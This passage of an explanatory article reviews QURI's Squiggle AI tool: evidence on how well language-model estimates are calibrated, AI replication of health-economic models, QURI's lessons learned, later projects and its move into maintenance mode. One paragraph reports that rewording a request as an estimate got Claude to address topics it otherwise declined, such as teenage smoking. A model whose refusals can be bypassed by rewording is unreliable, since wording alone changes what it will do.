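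The 63% figure does not apply directly to Squiggle AI, which used larger models than these and breaks a question into parts instead of generating the answer all at once. QURI has also replaced its language models since. But the result is consistent with QURI's own experience, and it gives some idea of how large the error could be.

Epstein and colleagues also found ways to improve the ranges. The most effective was to widen them by an amount calculated from other questions with known answers, which brought coverage close to the stated level. They hypothesized that a language model accounts for only some of the possibilities each time it answers. If so, asking repeatedly and combining the extremes of the ranges should recover the missing tails. This hypothesis gives users another reason to run a request several times and to treat differences between drafts as part of the uncertainty.

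At launch prices, a similar test would have cost QURI about $10 in computing for 500 single questions, or $50 to $175 for 500 complete workflows. Staff time would have been the main expense, especially for judging whole models instead of single ranges.

*OpenEstimate* (2025) found that probability estimates of this kind from six leading language models were about as informative as five samples of real data. The average of five random observations typically misses the true average by about 45% of a standard deviation, so the estimates are useful when there is no data but easy to improve on when there is some. If the same held for the Slack model, asking ten colleagues how much time they save would be more informative than the language model's guess, provided they could answer accurately.

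Health economists have tested a different skill, turning published cost-effectiveness models into working code, where the output can be checked against the published result. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* (Baser, 2026) reviewed this work and cited an experiment on lung cancer models in which 14 of 15 AI-written scripts ran without errors. All 14 came within 1% of the published cost-effectiveness ratio.

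Replicating a model is harder when the source omits inputs. In *Bringing cost-effectiveness models to life*, Hawkins, Thompson and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5 a paper on the antidepressant venlafaxine and asked for the model in R, a statistical programming language. The code ran the first time but did not reproduce the published results. ChatGPT identified three inputs that the paper had not fully reported, including the relapse rate on placebo, and estimated values that made the results match. Because it chose those values to fit the published results, the match does not show that they are correct. Three of the four authors worked for the drug company Viatris.

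An older system also had trouble with the structure. *Exploring The Feasibility Of Generative Artificial Intelligence In Replicating Health Economic Models* (Samur, Langer and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to rebuild a model of ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, using a tool built on GPT-4. The tool extracted the costs well but misread some of the health states and the probabilities of moving between them. It did considerably better when given a detailed technical report, but still could not work out all the probabilities.

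Most of this literature is thin and comes from interested parties. Baser cites a survey of 25 studies of generative AI in health economic evaluation, of which 92% were conference abstracts and 96% had company authors. The studies also give the language model a much easier job than Squiggle AI has, because their sources supply the structure and most of the numbers, while a Squiggle AI user may supply only a question. The results are good evidence that recent language models can code a well-specified cost-effectiveness model, at least in an established language such as R. The studies do not test whether a language model can choose the right comparison or guess a plan's chance of success, which were the weakest parts of the pandemic models.

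## What QURI concluded and what became of the tool

QURI added five lessons to its launch post. Three were about estimation: automating cost-effectiveness models looks feasible, language models will give estimates on questions where they decline to give advice, and readers find complex models hard to understand. The other two were about engineering. Separate prompts for separate steps worked better than one long prompt, and much of the work was listing and correcting common coding errors. The engineering lessons depended heavily on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on Squiggle being a young language, so they have become outdated faster.

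### Lessons about estimation

QURI called the problem tractable because a few months of work had produced a tool that its developers found useful, without any fundamental advance in language models. It was less sure that people would use this tool, especially without promotion, but saw significant potential in later ones. It also hoped for progress beyond cost-effectiveness models, in what it called strategic decision-making. Developers had put far more effort into using language models for narrow tasks such as coding than for this kind of work.

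Squiggle AI showed that a language model can produce a working cost-effectiveness model cheaply. QURI had no formal evaluation, so it couldn't show that the estimates were accurate enough to act on. Language models' progress in coding is also weak evidence of progress in strategy, because a buggy program fails within seconds, while a bad grant may never produce a clear sign that it was bad.

Gooen found from personal use that Claude was more willing to address sensitive topics when asked for estimates. Gooen had sometimes asked Claude which of a few decisions seemed best and got a very reluctant answer, but when asked to estimate the impact of each option and rank them, Claude did so right away. The launch example modeled taboo activities for a teenager. Claude usually refuses a direct request to estimate the benefits of smoking or recreational sex for teenagers, but within Squiggle AI it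 put a dollar value on the social capital a teenager gains from smoking. The range, $500 to $2,000 a year, was overconfident, but Gooen included the example to show that the system would make unconventional assumptions.

This is an advantage because an analysis of smoking would be incomplete without the reasons teenagers smoke. The estimate is also less shocking than it looks. If a year of healthy life is worth $50,000, then $2,000 is worth about two weeks of health, and smoking has a net benefit only if a year of it does less harm than that. But although rewording a question makes the language model more likely to answer, it gives the model no new information, so the answer can still be a poor guess.

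The third lesson is that generated models can be hard for readers to understand. People who write a model by hand learn how it works as they go, whereas Squiggle AI users get a couple of hundred lines of unfamiliar code within minutes. QURI pointed out that many readers don't program, and that results can depend heavily on exact definitions. One launch example gave a 24% probability of an "AGI Manhattan Project" within a decade, meaning a huge national effort to build AI with human-level general ability. That number is hard to use without knowing whether large subsidies to private companies would count. Another example needed two tables to present its estimates of the chance that a single vote would decide a US presidential election in various states.

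QURI still considered this problem a significant challenge after spending a lot of time on it through its style guide and the Playground, the editor that shows code and results side by side. A better language model may write clearer notes, but someone has to read them and decide whether the definitions fit the question.

### Lessons about prompts and code

QURI had split the work into steps partly because responses were limited to 200 lines, but that limit mostly disappeared within two months of the launch, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet arrived. Models' tendency to neglect long prompts was a more general weakness, and QURI expected to add many more specialised prompts to the original four.

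QURI had to supply the list of coding errors by hand because it used Squiggle. With a popular language such as Python, models learn this information in training. Improving Squiggle could also help. Version 0.10.0, which QURI released before the Fermi contest, added two kinds of type check that run before the program. A type check catches mistakes such as adding a number to a piece of text.

### The case for a separate language

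Commenting on *Introducing Squiggle AI*, Roman Leventov questioned whether QURI needed its own language and recommended running PyMC in marimo, a newer kind of Python notebook that already had free hosting, sharing and an AI assistant. Leventov conceded that PyMC might be somewhat more cumbersome for just combining a few distributions, but doubted that this justified maintaining a language and a web server. PyMC can also infer quantities from data, and Leventov suspected that its models could grow larger than Squiggle's.

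The Slack model shows how small the gap in syntax is. This Python version uses NumPy, a standard numerical library, and defines its own `to`:

```
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng()

def to(low, high):
    mean = (np.log(low) + np.log(high)) / 2
    sd = (np.log(high) - np.log(low)) / (2 * 1.645)
    return rng.lognormal(mean, sd, 100_000)

ratio = (10 * to(1, 4) * 40) / (10 * 9)
print(np.percentile(ratio, [5, 50, 95]))  # about 4.4, 8.9, 17.8
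```

The Python version's results match Squiggle's. A language model can write the four-line function without help, and a reader can ignore the function and look only at `to(1, 4)`. But the Python version has no interface where someone who doesn't program can change a range and see the effect. Gooen defended Squiggle mainly because of that interface.

Past experience had made Gooen wary of outside projects. People had once urged QURI to adopt the languages Julia and OCaml, and the lead developers of a promising OCaml library later left. Marimo was about a year old and seemed to have a team of two. Leventov replied that Marimo had since raised $5 million, but Gooen was also hesitant to rely on venture-backed software.

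This was a fair concern, but it applied equally to Squiggle, which depended on a small nonprofit that stopped developing software less than eighteen months later, while Python and NumPy have far more users and maintainers. Gooen's point that Squiggle AI could switch languages has held up better, since AI is often good at translating code. QURI was open to having the tool produce Python. Another commenter, nathanhb, suggested keeping Squiggle for people who understand probability but dislike complex code, and running Python behind the scenes.

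Squiggle AI also competed with general chatbots. The user who had recreated risk-modelling charts more easily in Claude expected Claude to improve within months, and called this a tough race for QURI. Gooen agreed, in the comments on *Introducing Squiggle AI*, that beating Claude or ChatGPT at many things was a challenge. Gooen imagined that Claude might one day call Squiggle AI to build a model, or that slow tools like Squiggle AI would build large models in advance and publish the results for chatbots to look up. In either case, users wouldn't need to know which tool had built the model.

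### What general agents changed

By early 2026 QURI was teaching researchers to use a general agent, a language model that can carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. QURI's *Workshop* (2026) shows people how to build research websites with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files, runs commands and searches the web. For the Slack model, Claude Code could look up the current subscription price, write the Python program, run it and fix any errors. It can do most of what QURI had to build for Squiggle AI, and it can also search the web, which Squiggle AI couldn't do at launch.

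Agents still benefit from written guidance. Claude Code reads a file of project instructions at the start of every session, much as Squiggle AI gives its language model information about Squiggle in every call. But a user can write the Claude Code file, or have the agent draft it, without building a separate application.

The estimates still need checking. QURI warned workshop participants that Claude "confidently produces numbers that are plausible but wrong", and told them to verify every dollar amount, percentage and date. It also warned that Claude often invents web addresses when it suggests further reading, and recommended asking it to search for real ones. A search can correct a price, but it can't find the number of hours a particular charity would save with Slack, because nobody has published that figure.

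QURI's own experience also shows that quick drafts leave a lot of work to do. It built LongTermWiki, an AI safety reference site with about 640 pages, mainly with Claude Code. The basic structure took one session, but the rest took months. QURI found that the most common mistake in its workshops was creating fifteen shallow pages instead of five good ones.

### RoastMyPost and opinion fuzzing

Two of QURI's later projects involved checking language models' output. In December 2025 it released RoastMyPost, which uses language models to review blog posts and research documents, and can do basic reviews of Squiggle models. According to QURI's *Announcing RoastMyPost*, the tool splits a document into chunks and runs narrow checks on each one. The fact check searches with Perplexity, while the maths check tries to verify simple sums with ordinary software before relying on a language model's judgement.

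This design follows the lesson that specialised steps work better than one big prompt. QURI also tried agents, but found them substantially slower and more expensive for marginal gains, and used a small one only for the maths check. A fixed sequence of steps could therefore still be better when cost and speed matter, even though agents could replace much of Squiggle AI's machinery.

But narrow checks can miss the context. One user found that the tool flagged a claim in the introduction as unsupported, although most of the post supported it. On LessWrong, a commenter under *Announcing RoastMyPost* reported the same problem and attributed it to the way the tool splits text into chunks, though it had also found two real errors. Narrow checks can also miss flaws in cost-effectiveness models, because a model can be wrong even if no single line of code looks wrong. The worst flaw in ALLFED's pandemic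 model was of this kind: it counted successes as benefits of planning when improvisation might have achieved them anyway.

QURI acknowledged a significant rate of false alarms. Suppose a post makes 50 factual claims, two of them wrong, and a checker catches both but also flags a tenth of the 48 true ones. It raises about seven flags, and fewer than a third of them are real errors. An author might be happy to check seven flags before publishing, but a reader who assumed all seven were errors would badly misjudge the post. QURI therefore recommended the tool for finding issues for a person to review.

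The other project addressed the disagreement between runs that Squiggle AI users had seen. In *Opinion fuzzing*, also from December 2025, Gooen proposed putting the same question to several language models, in many wordings and from several simulated perspectives, such as those of an energy analyst and a climate investor. The user would then average the answers and also study how they vary.

Gooen illustrated this with a hypothetical forecast of whether US solar capacity will exceed 500 gigawatts by 2030. In the example, a single call gives a probability of about 65%. Combining 20 wordings, five language models and four perspectives makes 400 calls, and their answers range from 35% to 85%, with a median of 62%. Asking whether the target "is achievable" also raises the answer by about 12 percentage points, which a user who asked only that version of the question could not have noticed.

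Simple forms of the technique already had a good record in forecasting. The top performer in one of Metaculus's AI forecasting competitions in late 2024 made eight calls to two language models, dropped the two most extreme answers and averaged the other six. Of the competition's prize winners, 76% took the median or mean of repeated calls. Gooen's addition of simulated perspectives is more speculative because the simulations may not reflect how real experts disagree. Gooen wanted tests before recommending them as a core part of the method.

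Gooen estimated that 400 short calls to a language model would cost $0.11 to $3.80, depending on the model. Running Squiggle AI 400 times at launch prices would have cost $40 to $140. It therefore makes more sense to build one model and sample opinions on the few inputs that most affect its result, such as the number of QALYs in the bottle-cap analysis.

Extra calls have limited value because language models share training data and make similar mistakes, as Gooen noted. If each answer's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of n answers has variance σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With a correlation of 0.5, averaging eight answers reduces the typical error to 75% of a single answer's, and averaging 400 reduces it only to 71%, about the same as averaging two independent answers. Extra calls can still show which wordings change the result.

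### The end of development

Gooen announced on 19 June 2026, in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, that QURI would do no new research or software development. Gooen was leaving to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind, having decided after much deliberation that this had a higher expected value than continuing QURI. The announcement cites limited compute budgets and growing concern that extremely capable AI may arrive soon as pressures behind the decision. It does not cite Squiggle AI's results as a reason.

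QURI now has no full-time employees, though Gooen remains president of its board and a few part-time contractors will stay on. Guesstimate, Squiggle Hub and RoastMyPost will keep running, with security updates but no major changes. QURI has enough committed funding for at least four years of basic maintenance. It is closing Metaforecast, a forecast search tool recommended in the Squiggle AI launch post, and Foretold, an older forecasting project, neither of which has worked for some time.

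The announcement doesn't mention Squiggle AI by name. The tool runs on Squiggle Hub, so it will presumably stay online, but it needs more upkeep than the Squiggle language. Squiggle code can run in a browser indefinitely, while Squiggle AI relies on outside language models, so someone has to pay for the calls and switch models when providers retire them.

Funding had also been difficult. When a commenter offered to take over QURI with about $1 million over two years, Gooen replied that QURI had mostly asked for much less, one year at a time, and that raising it was "definitely not trivial". Most funders in effective altruism by then focused on areas such as technical AI safety and biological risks. The FTX Future Fund and later a forecasting fund at Coefficient Giving were interested in QURI's kind of work, but both closed fairly quickly. Gooen also thought there was little to take over besides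 the software, a simple brand and a niche community, so a new organisation might serve just as well.

That same month, Gooen released a collection of unpublished drafts and notes that Claude had helped organise and summarise. They date back to 2017 and most are fairly old, so most probably predate Squiggle AI.

The same commenter asked why Guesstimate and Squiggle had not become businesses. Gooen answered that the market was small, that reaching a larger one would probably have meant changing the product, and that selling to companies was less motivating than helping altruistic researchers. Gooen still thought Squiggle had many strengths, but doubted it was valuable enough to support a large company now that language models were so much more powerful.
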